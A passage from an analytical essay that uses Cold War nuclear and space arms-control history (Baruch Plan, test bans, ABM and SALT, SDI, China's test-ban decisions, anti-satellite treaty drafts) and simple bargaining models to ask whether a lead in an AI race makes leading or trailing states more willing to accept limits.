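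Alliances also affected whether powers accepted limits. Britain refused Germany's terms because of its ties to France, and Muraviev doubted that Germany would let Austria-Hungary sign an agreement with Russia. Japan, by contrast, was losing its alliance with Britain, which the Washington conference replaced with a four-power promise to consult in a crisis. If Japan had rejected the ratio, it would have faced the American fleet without a British ally. This gave it another reason to sign, one that had little to do with how many ships it was behind.

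## How did the Soviet Union and China respond to nuclear limits while they were behind?

The Soviet Union is the best historical test of how a lead affects willingness to accept limits, because it negotiated with the United States for four decades while the gap between them changed. In 1946, when it had no atomic bombs, it refused an American plan that would have stopped it from building any. It signed limits in 1963, 1972 and 1987, when it had thousands of nuclear weapons. China denounced the 1963 treaty, a partial test ban, a year before it tested its first bomb, and signed a wider ban in 1996.

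Warhead totals give a rough idea of the gap. The American figures below come from declassified records, and the Soviet figures are Western estimates. All figures except those in the first row are rounded.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads | Where the Soviet Union was behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 9 | 0 | First atomic bomb, by 49 months |
| 1963 | 28,000 | 4,000 | Numbers of warheads, bombers and missiles |
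| 1967 | 31,000 | 8,000 | Numbers of warheads and long-range missiles |
| 1972 | 27,000 | 15,000 | Missiles with multiple warheads, by about 60 months |
| 1986 | 23,000 | 40,000 | Space-based missile defence, by 48 to 60 months |

By 1986 the Soviet Union had more warheads than the United States, but it was still years behind in a technology that worried its leaders.

### The American monopoly, 1946

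On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority with powers of inspection. Violators would face "immediate and certain" punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, taking each step only after the matching stage of international control had begun to work, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

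Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later by proposing the opposite order. States would first agree to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, and only then discuss how to check compliance. The Soviet Union would also keep its veto.

Baruch's plan would have ended in a common ceiling of zero weapons, but until then it would have resembled a freeze in place. The Soviet Union would have had to stop work on a bomb and show inspectors its uranium and laboratories while the United States still had bombs. If the United States had then stopped disarming partway, the Soviet Union would have lost time and exposed its programme for nothing. Even after the United States had given up its last bomb, its scientists would have known how to make another.

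The sequence Gromyko proposed shifted the risk to the United States, which would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. In its report that December (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1946), the Commission concluded that a ban alone could not protect states that complied from states that cheated. Ten members voted for the report, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept the plan from going further.

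Soviet cables from that autumn, which the historian David Holloway discusses in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that the public negotiation had little to do with the decision to build a bomb. In October a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, then proposed adding permanent international inspection to the Soviet plan, and Stalin approved. But Stalin had begun a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945 and never stopped it. Holloway concludes that the Soviet leaders' careful attention to the talks does not mean they thought an agreement possible or desirable. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb.

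Stalin knew he was behind, so ignorance of the American lead cannot explain why he refused nuclear limits. In the worked example, a state 49 months behind should be eager to sign, but only because the example assumes that finishing second is almost as bad as disaster. Finishing second was more tolerable for the Soviet Union, because its own bomb would help protect it even if it came four years after the American one, and nine American bombs did not give the United States a decisive advantage. If second place is that tolerable in the example, the trailing state refuses however far behind it is.

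### The test bans, 1958–63

In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing if others did. The United States and Britain completed their own series that autumn, and from November all three stopped testing. By then the United States had carried out nearly 200 tests and the Soviet Union a little over 80. The moratorium preserved the American advantage in test data, but no treaty prevented either side from leaving it.

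The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 with a large series that included a 50-megaton bomb, the most powerful ever exploded. Premier Nikita Khrushchev was in the middle of a crisis over Berlin, which explains the timing better than the Soviet lag in test data that the freeze had preserved. His weapons designers also had new warheads to try, France had begun testing in 1960, and President Eisenhower had already said that the United States was free to resume.

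Negotiators failed to agree on a treaty banning all nuclear tests. Underground explosions can look like small earthquakes on a seismograph, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union claimed that each country's own detection equipment was enough. ACDA (2025), a declassified history of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, records that after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year as a political concession, along with three automatic seismic stations on the territory of the nuclear powers. The Americans came down to seven inspections, but Khrushchev would not go above three.

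The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain settled for a ban that left out underground tests. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which they signed in August 1963, banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It needed no inspectors, because these tests are much easier to detect from a distance than underground ones.

The Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, when it had about one warhead for every seven American ones. But the treaty constrained it little, since both sides had just completed large series of atmospheric tests and could keep developing warheads by testing underground. The Cuban Missile Crisis had also frightened both governments, and Khrushchev hoped that the treaty would isolate China, by then his rival for leadership of the communist world. The case therefore shows that a state can accept limits while far behind, but not that being behind made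 it more willing to do so.

### Missile defence and the bargaining chip, 1967–72

In June 1967 President Lyndon Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey. The United States had 1,054 land-based long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had about 600, but the Soviets were building theirs faster. They had also begun to install anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) around Moscow to destroy incoming warheads. Johnson wanted to set a date for talks to prevent an ABM race.

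US defence secretary Robert McNamara argued over lunch with Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin that missile defences were destabilising because each side would answer the other's defences by building more missiles. Kosygin listened with some bemusement, according to the National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021).

Read later summarised Kosygin's objections from the record in *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*. Kosygin said that offensive weapons were the real cause of tension, and that he would agree with McNamara only if the two sides considered offence and defence together. When Johnson replied that the United States already meant both, Kosygin said he was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones. He also thought talks about cutting military budgets could only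 be academic while the Vietnam War continued.

A limit on defences alone would have held the Soviet Union back in the area where it had started first, while leaving it behind in missiles. American diplomats saw that this might look like an attempt to preserve a US lead. In an August 1967 letter to Secretary of State Dean Rusk, released by the National Security Archive, an American in Moscow reported telling the Soviet ambassador to Washington that "we were not trying to freeze an advantage". The writer also wondered whether Soviet concern about China was behind the delay.

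The Soviet answer changed a year later. In September 1967 McNamara had announced a limited American ABM system called Sentinel. On 24 June 1968 the Senate voted down an attempt to delay it, and three days later Gromyko, by then foreign minister, said his government was ready to discuss limits on both offensive and defensive missiles. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August postponed the talks. President Richard Nixon then replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, a system designed mainly to protect American missile silos. In August 1969 an amendment to stop Safeguard failed in the Senate on a 50–50 tie, and the vice president also voted against it. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November.

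Nixon and his supporters claimed that Safeguard was a bargaining chip that the Soviet Union would make concessions to stop. Gromyko's statement came three days after the Senate's vote on Sentinel, which fits that claim but may be a coincidence. Better evidence is that in 1970 Soviet negotiators proposed an agreement on ABMs alone, the kind of deal Kosygin had said he could not accept. They are unlikely to have proposed it if they thought the American system was harmless.

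But the Soviet government had agreed to talks more than a year before the Safeguard vote, so the vote cannot have caused that decision. The threat of an American missile defense system had also failed to secure a date for talks at Glassboro. Johnson told Kosygin there that he was holding back from full development to give talks a chance, but Kosygin still would not name a date.

The rival explanation is that the Soviet Union would negotiate only once it was roughly level with the United States. Its land-based missiles grew from about 600 at the time of the Glassboro summit to more than 1,000 when the talks opened, about the same as the American total. In a 1968 commentary reproduced in Bill Downs CBS's *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity* (2016), an American broadcaster argued that the Soviet general staff would never have approved negotiations unless it felt sure of parity. He inferred this from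 events rather than Soviet documents, but the timing of the missile buildup supports his argument.

The two explanations are compatible. By 1970 the Soviet Union had nearly caught up with the United States in missile numbers, so it could discuss offensive missiles without locking itself into second place. But Safeguard meant it faced a new gap in missile defence, which helps explain why it wanted limits on defences so much.

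The ABM Treaty of May 1972 limited each side to two defended sites and 200 interceptors, and a later protocol halved both limits. A separate interim agreement froze missile launchers for five years. It left the United States with 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union with about 1,600, including those under construction. Each side could count the other's launchers by satellite, so neither had to admit inspectors. The Soviet Union accepted the freeze only after it had passed the United States in the number of launchers.

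### Why the 1972 agreements left multiple warheads out

A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several warheads that can hit separate targets. The United States first tested one in August 1968, and the Soviet Union followed in 1973. The 1972 agreement limited launchers but not warheads, so both sides could still put more warheads on each missile. For example, giving 550 single-warhead missiles three warheads each adds 1,100 warheads without adding any launchers. In 1972 the United States had fewer missiles than the Soviet Union but more than twice as many long-range warheads.

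The United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a ban on MIRVs in 1970. Both proposals would have banned deployment. The American one would also have banned testing and required on-site inspections, while the Soviet one would have banned production but allowed tests.

Each side offered terms that suited its position. The American version would have preserved the American lead, because the Soviet Union would have stopped before its first test while the United States kept the results of nearly two years of testing. The Soviet version would have let Soviet engineers catch up while forbidding the United States to deploy what it had developed, and the Americans had no reliable way to see what Soviet factories were making. The American offer may not have been serious, because American officials expected the Soviet Union to refuse inspectors. The American armed forces also wanted the weapon,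 and began to deploy it in June 1970.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missiles with MIRVs after the Soviet Union had caught up technically. At Vladivostok in November 1974, they agreed on an equal ceiling of 1,320 such missiles, high enough for both to keep deploying them for years. By then the Americans had begun to worry that the larger Soviet missiles could carry more warheads than their own.

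### The Strategic Defense Initiative, 1983–87

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced research into defences that could destroy Soviet missiles in flight, partly from space. This became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars". Soviet leaders feared that such a system would help the United States strike first. For example, a defence that stopped 99% of warheads would let through 100 if the Soviet Union launched 10,000, but only ten if an American first strike had already destroyed nine-tenths of the 10,000.

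Internal papers from 1986 show unusually clearly what the Soviet government wanted. Holloway published four of them in *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik*, including a long background paper on nuclear and space weapons. According to that paper, the two countries were about level in research on ground-based defences, but Soviet research on space-based defences was four to five years behind American research because it had started later and had poorer optics, computers and sensors.

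The background paper recommended keeping the ABM Treaty in force for at least ten years, to delay the American system and to "gain time to conduct analogous work in our own country". Consistent with the incentive argument, the Soviet Union wanted to slow the leader, but it also meant to use the delay to catch up.

The paper also calculated which limits on nuclear tests would suit the Soviet Union. The country had stopped testing in 1985 without persuading the United States to join, and the paper said that this had put it behind in some new weapons. If the Americans would not join a moratorium at once, the paper suggested agreeing to a ban that began one or two years later, so that Soviet scientists could first catch up by testing faster. It preferred to set the maximum size of explosions between 10 and 50 kilotons, because a lower limit would give American scientists an advantage from their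 better computers and laboratories. An identical limit for both sides could therefore still widen the gap, depending on where it was set.

The Soviet Union also raced. In July 1985 it approved two large research programmes, one on ground-based defences and one on space weapons, according to a senior Soviet official's papers cited in Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War*. Most of the projects predated SDI, the American missile-defence programme, which the Soviet defence industry used to win support for them. The approval did not commit the Soviet Union to deploying anything, though the Moscow missile-defence system at the centre of the ground-based programme entered experimental service in 1989.

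Mikhail Gorbachev, Soviet leader since 1985, met Reagan in Reykjavik, Iceland, in October 1986. Shortly before, he told the Politburo, the top Soviet decision-making body, that the country would be drawn into an arms race "beyond our strength" if it did not make concessions. At the meeting, he offered to halve long-range nuclear weapons and remove medium-range missiles from Europe if the United States would keep to the ABM Treaty for ten years and confine work on space-based defences to laboratories. Reagan would not accept the laboratory limit, and the meeting ended without an agreement.

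Reagan offered to share the missile defense technology once it worked. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) reports that Gorbachev did not believe him, remarking that the United States would not even share milking machines. Georgy Arbatov, an adviser to Gorbachev, told the Americans that their proposals required "an exceptional level of trust". The offer might have removed the Soviet disadvantage, but it was only a promise, and the United States would have had little reason to keep it.

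At first the Soviet Union insisted that its arms control proposals be accepted as a package, including limits on the US Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). On 26 February 1987 the Politburo decided to negotiate on intermediate-range missiles separately, and in December Gorbachev and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which put no limits on SDI.

The INF Treaty banned a whole class of missiles for both countries. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846, according to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019). Gorbachev also gave up the new SS-23 missile, although Soviet officials said its range was too short for the treaty to cover. He accepted more intrusive inspections than the Americans wanted. Many Soviet officers resented these concessions, but the military broadly supported the treaty because the American missiles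 in Europe could reach Soviet territory so quickly.

### Did SDI move the Soviet Union?

Supporters of SDI believe that it forced Soviet leaders to make concessions by confronting them with a contest they could not afford. Gorbachev's warning about a race beyond Soviet strength fits this view, as do the background paper's estimate of the technological gap and the prominence of SDI at Reykjavik. Reagan saw the Soviet package as an attempt to kill the programme, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260*. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, has long felt that it played some role in ending the Cold War, according to the introduction to Yonas in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. He has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but many people who never worked on the programme agree with it.

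Podvig argues that SDI delayed agreement. The Soviet Union returned to arms talks in early 1985 without changing its main positions, and only after the Americans had accepted its demand that the talks include space weapons. He found no sign that the Soviet Union ever considered trading its long-range missiles for limits on SDI. He reads the Soviet demands at Reykjavik as an attempt to remove an obstacle to the deep cuts Moscow already wanted.

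Soviet experts had also come to doubt that SDI would work. A commission led by the physicist Evgeny Velikhov thought prototypes of laser and similar weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The Soviet defence industry proposed cheaper ways to counter a missile defence, such as decoys, missiles that burned out faster and weapons to destroy American satellites. According to Podvig, these plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to reduce their missiles without first stopping SDI.

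The timing weakens that last step. The Politburo asked for proposals on countermeasures two days after Reykjavik, but the main programmes reached the Defence Council only in July 1987, five months after the Politburo had separated the missile talks from SDI. However, some of the work had started by 1984, and Savranskaya and Blanton note that scientists had told Gorbachev before Reykjavik that defences would be easy and cheap to counter.

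The documents on the decision mostly support Podvig. The day before the Politburo met, Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev sent him a memorandum arguing for separate talks. Yakovlev wrote that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened Reagan and that only a major new initiative could produce an agreement before he left office. The Soviet Union was also about to resume nuclear testing, which would damage its image in Europe. Yakovlev said little in the memorandum about Soviet security or SDI. According to minutes published by the National Security Archive, Gorbachev argued at the meeting that separate talks would make the greatest impression on public opinion. But he also complained that the Americans were stalling to win time for SDI, so he was still worried about the programme.

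Other accounts give more weight to personal trust. *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (2018) credits Reagan's goodwill and his wish to abolish nuclear weapons with reassuring Gorbachev. On this view, the United States' restrained manner helped more than its technological lead.

SDI seems to have made Soviet leaders want limits on it, as the incentive argument predicts, but it also made the one agreement that would have included such limits harder to reach. The American missiles in Europe are a better candidate for a bargaining chip. In 1981, before the United States had deployed any of them, the Soviet Union rejected Reagan's proposal to ban the whole class. It walked out of the talks when deployment began in 1983, then accepted a similar ban four years later. Those missiles existed and could be scrapped in exchange for Soviet ones, whereas SDI was a research programme that Reagan was unwilling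 to trade. But Gorbachev came to power in between, so the change cannot be attributed to the missiles alone.

### China, 1963 and 1996

China had no nuclear weapons when the Partial Test Ban Treaty opened for signature in August 1963. The Soviet Union had stopped helping China build a bomb in 1959, and China was about a year from completing one by itself. The Chinese government denounced the treaty as a fraud meant to protect the existing nuclear powers' monopoly. It called instead for the complete destruction of nuclear weapons, which, like Gromyko's 1946 proposal, would have required the states that were ahead to disarm.

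China's suspicion had some basis. President Kennedy hoped that the treaty would hinder the Chinese programme, and he told his negotiator to find out whether Khrushchev would consider acting against the programme. Khrushchev showed no interest. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, exploding it in the atmosphere, which the treaty would have forbidden if China had signed.

By the 1990s China had a small arsenal that could survive at least some attacks, and its scientists were working on lighter warheads for a new generation of missiles. China kept testing while diplomats in Geneva negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear explosions. It carried out its last test on 29 July 1996, announced a moratorium starting the next day, and signed the treaty on 24 September, the day the treaty opened for signature. Like the United States, China has never ratified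 it.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty was a freeze that left China far behind the United States. China had carried out 45 tests, while the United States had carried out more than 1,000, and American laboratories were much better at simulating explosions on computers. China had perhaps 200 to 250 warheads, while the United States had about 10,000. China signed anyway, which counts against the idea that a trailing state will always reject a freeze when the lead is large.

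China won some concessions in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, including a rule that at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council must approve an on-site inspection. It also faced strong pressure from non-nuclear states, and would have looked isolated if it had refused to sign. But the timing suggests it was waiting until it had finished the tests it most needed. After that, more testing was worth less to it than good relations and an end to testing by others.

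### What the sequence shows about a ceiling

The Soviet Union and China both refused nuclear limits when they were furthest behind, and became more willing to sign once they had arsenals of their own. The Soviet Union refused in 1946 but signed in 1972, and China refused in 1963 but signed in 1996. This doesn't fit a pattern in which willingness rises with the lead and then levels off, because each country would then have been at least as willing to sign at the earlier date.

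This history doesn't establish that a larger lead makes the trailing state less willing to accept limits, because the terms, the Soviet leaders and the means of verification also changed. In 1946 the United States asked the Soviet Union to give up the bomb before it had one, while the 1963 treaty let the Soviet Union continue testing underground. Stalin and Gorbachev wanted different things from the West. By 1972, satellites had made it possible to count missiles without inspectors, which removed an obstacle unrelated to who was ahead.

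The Soviet Union responded very differently to technological gaps of roughly the same length. It was four to five years behind the United States in the bomb in 1946, in MIRVs in 1970 and in space-based defences in 1986. In 1946 it refused the American terms, in 1970 it proposed a ban that would let it catch up, and in 1986 it offered to halve its long-range weapons in return for limits on the United States.

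By 1970 the Soviet Union already had enough weapons to deter an attack, so a freeze on a new technology might leave it at a disadvantage but would not leave it defenceless. China was in a similar position in 1996. A trailing state seems most willing to accept limits when it feels safe overall but expects to fall behind in something new. This suggests that willingness rises and then falls as the leader's lead grows, rather than rising and levelling off, but a handful of cases cannot show where the peak lies.

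In only two of these disputes did the proposed terms stay nearly the same while the balance changed. The Soviet Union resisted ABM limits in 1967 but wanted them by 1970, and it refused a ban on intermediate-range missiles in 1981 but accepted one in 1987. Both times, the United States had begun building the weapons in question in between, which suggests that building a particular weapon can help persuade a rival to limit it. But the Soviet Union was not far behind overall when it agreed in either case, so these cases provide little evidence about whether a larger US lead would have made it more willing to agree.

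A large lead in AI may also give the trailing state a stronger motive to accept limits than the nuclear lead did. A state with a few hundred warheads can deter one with thousands, so second place in the nuclear race was tolerable. If an AI system several months behind the best one gave similar protection, a trailing state could refuse a slowdown and wait, as Stalin did. If it gave none, refusing would be much more dangerous than it was in 1946.

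## Does a larger lead make the leader less willing to agree?

Both states have to agree to a deal. A larger lead lowers the trailing state's chance of winning the race, which makes a deal more attractive to it, but raises the leader's chance by the same amount. The leader may therefore lose interest in a deal just as the trailing state comes to want one.

### The terms both sides would accept

Bargaining theorists call the terms that both sides prefer to no deal the bargaining range.

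Suppose the agreement in the worked example is worth 100 points in total. An equal split gives each state 50, as before, but negotiators can shift points from one to the other, for example by letting the leader keep more of its advantage in chips. The leader's no-deal value follows the same formula as the trailing state's, with 1 − q(L) as its chance of arriving first. At parity, each state needs at least 44 points to agree. With a six-month lead, the leader needs 66.8 and the trailing state 21.2. The two minimums add up to 88 whatever the lead, which leaves 12 points to bargain over.

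A larger lead shifts the terms in the leader's favour, but the range of deals both sides would accept stays the same width, as in Fearon's example of dividing $100. The leader would refuse an equal split at any lead longer than about a month.

The range shrinks if a longer lead also makes the race safer, perhaps because the leader uses the extra time for testing. Suppose the chance of disaster falls from 20% at parity to 5% at a lead of 24 months.

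| Lead in months | Chance of disaster | Least the leader would accept | Least the trailing state would accept | Points left to bargain over | Trailing state's gain from an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 44 | 44 | 12 | 6 |
| 6 | 15% | 70.9 | 22.6 | 6.5 | 27.4 |
| 12 | 10% | 84.5 | 14.5 | 1 | 35.5 |
| 24 | 5% | 94.2 | 10.3 | None | 39.7 |

With a 24-month lead, the trailing state would gain more than six times as much from an equal split as it would at parity, but no terms would satisfy both sides. The agreement's only advantage over the race for the two states together is that it removes the danger, so their combined gain is smaller when the race is safer.

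The leader would accept a freeze in place more readily than a common ceiling, because a freeze protects its lead. Suppose each month of lead makes a freeze worth 2 points more to the leader and 2 points less to the trailing state, and the chance of disaster stays at 20%. The leader would sign at leads below two months or above about 13 months. In between, it would rather race, because the first few months of lead improve its prospects in the race faster than they raise the value of a freeze. The trailing state would sign at leads below about 20 months, so both would accept a freeze at leads between about 13 and 20 months. With other numbers, that range would shift or disappear.

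### The footrace argument

Goldstein and Salib argue that a leader far ahead may have good reason to keep racing. They imagine a ten-mile footrace for $50 million in which the loser is shot. A runner who starts at mile 9.5 should run as fast as possible, but two runners at the start line should agree to cancel the race if they can, because each has an even chance of dying.

Suppose a runner considers death as bad as losing $200 million. Running at even odds is then worth 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 200 = −$75 million, so cancelling is better. With a 99% chance of winning, running is worth $47.5 million. Running becomes the better choice once the chance of winning passes 80%. In the worked example, the leader has an 80% chance when it is about five and a half months ahead.

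If AI has momentum, so that each step ahead is worth more than the last, the leader has even more reason to continue. But in March 2025, Goldstein and Salib advised the United States to race less if China had caught up. They proposed a joint laboratory with an American and a Chinese chief executive, in which the two governments would share control and profits equally. Each country would need to be confident that this laboratory had the world's best models, but would not have to monitor every other model.

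Amodei, by contrast, expects that both superpowers would have every reason to continue at parity. The disagreement depends largely on whether each rival can trust the other to stop. At parity, an agreement may be worth more to the leader than with a long lead, but a secret advance of a few months could also decide the race. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that each country would worry about the other racing in secret. They cite New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, as evidence that verification can work, although its inspections had broken down by the time they wrote.

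### Why a leader might slow down anyway

A leader with a secure lead can slow down without falling behind. Amodei's proposal to use part of a long American lead for safety relies on this.

But a leader that slows down alone can decide when to resume and doesn't have to admit inspectors. If its precautions make the race much safer, they also reduce what both sides would gain from a treaty, as in the table. However, a leader that already plans to pause for six months gives up little by asking its rival to pause too.

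Shared danger is a stronger reason to sign and can persuade a leader to stop, but the leader must fear it considerably more than a state at parity does. In the worked example, a state at parity would accept an equal split only if the chance of disaster was above 9%. The threshold rises to 40% for a leader six months ahead and 47% for a leader 12 months ahead. If the leader valued disaster at −100 instead of 0, making it far worse than second place, the threshold at 12 months would fall to 23%. These figures assume that the agreement's value stays the same however dangerous the race is.

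A very large lead does not always stop a leader from proposing limits. The United States proposed the Baruch Plan in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs, though the plan let it keep them at first.

### Soviet proposals on anti-satellite weapons

The United States refused several proposals to limit weapons in space, but it was not ahead in every respect. *ASAT Arms Control*, from a 1985 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reports that American officials considered the Soviet anti-satellite weapon operational, while the potentially more capable American one was still untested when the two countries held talks in 1978 and 1979. A short moratorium would have stopped Soviet tests in space while letting the Americans continue research on the ground, but an indefinite test ban might have kept the United States behind. The talks lapsed after the Soviet invasion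 of Afghanistan.

In August 1981 the Soviet Union proposed a treaty that would have banned weapons of any kind in orbit, including on reusable crewed spacecraft (United Nations, *Conclusion of a Treaty on the Prohibition of the Stationing of Weapons*, 1981). The American space shuttle had first flown that April. Each country would have used its own satellites and other equipment to check compliance.

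William Stearman of the National Security Council staff thought the shuttle's performance might have prompted the proposal. He wrote in a memorandum, now in the Reagan Library's *Science/Space, etc* folder, that the Soviets "characteristically seek arms control agreements when they see us forging ahead". This is the incentive argument, but Stearman was inferring Soviet motives rather than reporting what Soviet leaders had said.

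The 1981 draft would have required little of the Soviet Union, because both countries could have kept anti-satellite weapons launched from the ground or from aircraft. In August 1983, five months after Reagan announced the research that became SDI, the Soviet Union offered more in a second draft, which would have required countries to destroy existing anti-satellite systems and create no new ones (United Nations, *Conclusion of a Treaty on the Prohibition of the Use of Force*, 1983). The Soviet Union would have lost a working weapon, and the United States one still in development. But the draft would also have banned military use of crewed spacecraft, which would have restricted the American space shuttle.

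The Reagan administration refused to negotiate on either draft. The second did not define an anti-satellite system, and *ASAT Arms Control* notes that it was unclear how the draft would treat the missile-defence interceptors around Moscow, which might also be able to hit satellites. Verification was another problem. In a comment on two congressional resolutions, a document the CIA has released, the US government argued that even a little cheating could be dangerous because American security depended on a small number of satellites.

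In a March 1984 letter to Congress, Reagan also cited the threat from Soviet satellites that could locate targets (Reagan Library 1984). Better verification would not have resolved this objection, because the United States wanted to be able to destroy those satellites in a war.

The United States had both a leader's reason to reject limits on future technology and a trailing state's reason to reject a freeze on existing weapons. It had better technology and may have expected to overtake the Soviet Union if it kept working. But in 1986 the White House still complained of a "Soviet monopoly on ASAT capability" (Reagan Library, 1986).

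### The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty

On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would leave the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been when it signed the treaty, and it wanted to keep it. President Vladimir Putin called the American decision a mistake, but he could not prevent it, and the United States left on 13 June 2002.

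This fits the view that a leader becomes less willing to accept limits as its lead grows. However, Bush said he wanted to defend against terrorists and hostile states with a few missiles, such as North Korea, and the treaty bound none of them. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had also made it easier to argue for new defences. American officials might have wanted to leave the treaty even if Russia had kept pace.

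In May 2002, between the notice and the withdrawal, Bush and Putin signed a separate treaty to reduce deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 on each side. The United States refused limits on missile defence, where it was ahead, but accepted them on warheads, where the two countries were roughly level.

### The Russian and Chinese drafts of 2008 and 2014

Two weeks after the United States left the ABM Treaty, Russia and China submitted the outline of a treaty on space weapons to the Conference on Disarmament, a forum in Geneva where states negotiate arms control. They submitted a full draft in February 2008. According to the Stimson Center's *Russia and China Propose Treaty Banning Space Weapons*, the draft would have extended the existing ban on weapons of mass destruction in orbit to cover all other weapons.

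The draft would have prohibited attacks on other countries' satellites, but not ground-based missiles that could reach them. China had destroyed one of its own old satellites with such a missile in January 2007. The United States was about to shoot down a failing satellite, and the Stimson Center notes that the draft would not have prohibited that test or similar ones by Russia and China. The Space Review's *The 2014 PPWT* points out that the revised draft of June 2014 left the same gap.

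The definition of a space weapon was also hard to apply because it depended on whether someone had built or converted a device to do damage. A satellite that can approach another to repair it might also be able to disable it, and outside observers may not know which its owner intends. Both drafts left verification measures to a possible later agreement. They also allowed countries to develop and store space weapons on the ground, so a country could have prepared to deploy them quickly if the treaty collapsed.

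In September 2014 the American ambassador to the conference called the revised draft of the space weapons treaty "fundamentally flawed", according to SpaceNews. AFP's *US dismisses 'hypocritical' draft space weapons treaty* (2018) reported that another American official called it "hollow and hypocritical". The Bush, Obama and Trump administrations all opposed the treaty, so one president's hostility to arms control cannot explain the American position.

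The terms were also worse for the United States than for the countries proposing them. They would have ruled out missile interceptors in orbit, which the United States was best placed to develop, while leaving Russia and China the ground-launched missiles that threatened American satellites. In 2022 the United States offered a limit that suited it better. It had already carried out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, and it promised not to conduct any more and asked other countries to make the same promise. Russia and China voted against a UN resolution supporting the idea.

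All three countries were meanwhile testing various space weapons, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Rejects Russia-Led UN Proposal to Limit Militarization of Space*. In 2020 the Russian satellite Cosmos 2543 released what NTI's *PAROS Treaty* describes as a space-based anti-satellite weapon, though Russia denied it was a weapon. If the American account is right, Russia was testing in orbit the kind of weapon its own draft would have banned. China's 2007 test is weaker evidence of insincerity because it used a ground-based missile, which the draft allowed.

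### Limits that suit the leader

A leader may refuse limits where it is ahead and seek them where it is not. The historian John Maurer describes this practice in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), which distinguishes three purposes. States may pursue disarmament, by reducing weapons and the influence of those who promote them; stability, by limiting weapons that encourage a first strike; or advantage, by preserving a favourable balance of power. A state pursuing advantage can seek stricter limits on its rival than on itself, or equal limits on a technology that helps its rival more. Maurer warns against treating talks as evidence of cooperation, since states often use them to compete.

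In a later study he turns this into advice for American negotiators. As NPEC's *Making Arms Control Competitive Again* summarises it, the United States should avoid limiting technologies in which it has a decisive advantage. It should seek equal limits where it can compete but not dominate, and let rivals lead in weapons it does not want. An American government that followed this advice would become less willing to limit frontier AI as its lead approached a decisive advantage, even if China became more willing.

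The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks fit this pattern. According to a summary of his book on the talks, Maurer argues that American leaders wanted to steer nuclear competition towards areas where the United States had an advantage. The 1972 agreement, for example, limited launchers but not multiple warheads, in which the United States led. *Diverting the Arms Race*, a Wilson Center paper, concludes that the agreement spurred the arms race and led to a sizeable buildup. A leading power can therefore sign a treaty without agreeing to slow down in the areas that matter most.

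### What proposals and treaties can hide

A government may propose a treaty because it wants one, or because it expects a refusal that will embarrass its rival. *ASAT Arms Control* reports that American experts disagreed about which motive lay behind the Soviet draft treaties. The Soviet Union did benefit when the United States refused to negotiate, because non-aligned governments and many people in allied countries criticized the refusal.

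The exchanges of 1984 were also ambiguous. In June the Soviet Union offered talks on space weapons and a moratorium on testing them. The United States agreed to talk but would not accept the moratorium, and it also wanted to discuss how to resume negotiations on nuclear missiles. Soviet officials replied that this made talks impossible. By then the two sides seemed to be arguing mainly over who would take the blame. Yet in January 1985 they agreed to discuss nuclear and space weapons together, and they began negotiating in March.

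Suppose half of all trailing states sincerely want a treaty. If 90% of those states propose one, and 60% of the others propose one for propaganda, a proposal should raise an observer's estimate that the state is sincere only from 50% to 60%. Even generous terms may be weak evidence of sincerity if the proposer is confident that the leader will reject them.

Commitments that a country makes without waiting for the other side's answer are better evidence. In August 1983 the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov told visiting American senators that his country would stop testing anti-satellite weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Impact of Reagan’s Strategic Defense Initiative*. But the Soviet Union gave up fairly little by promising this, because its engineers had already tested their interceptor many times.

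States can also make sincere proposals for reasons unrelated to the lead. Podvig (2013) argues that Gorbachev sought talks on SDI partly to get American help restraining the Soviet military industry.

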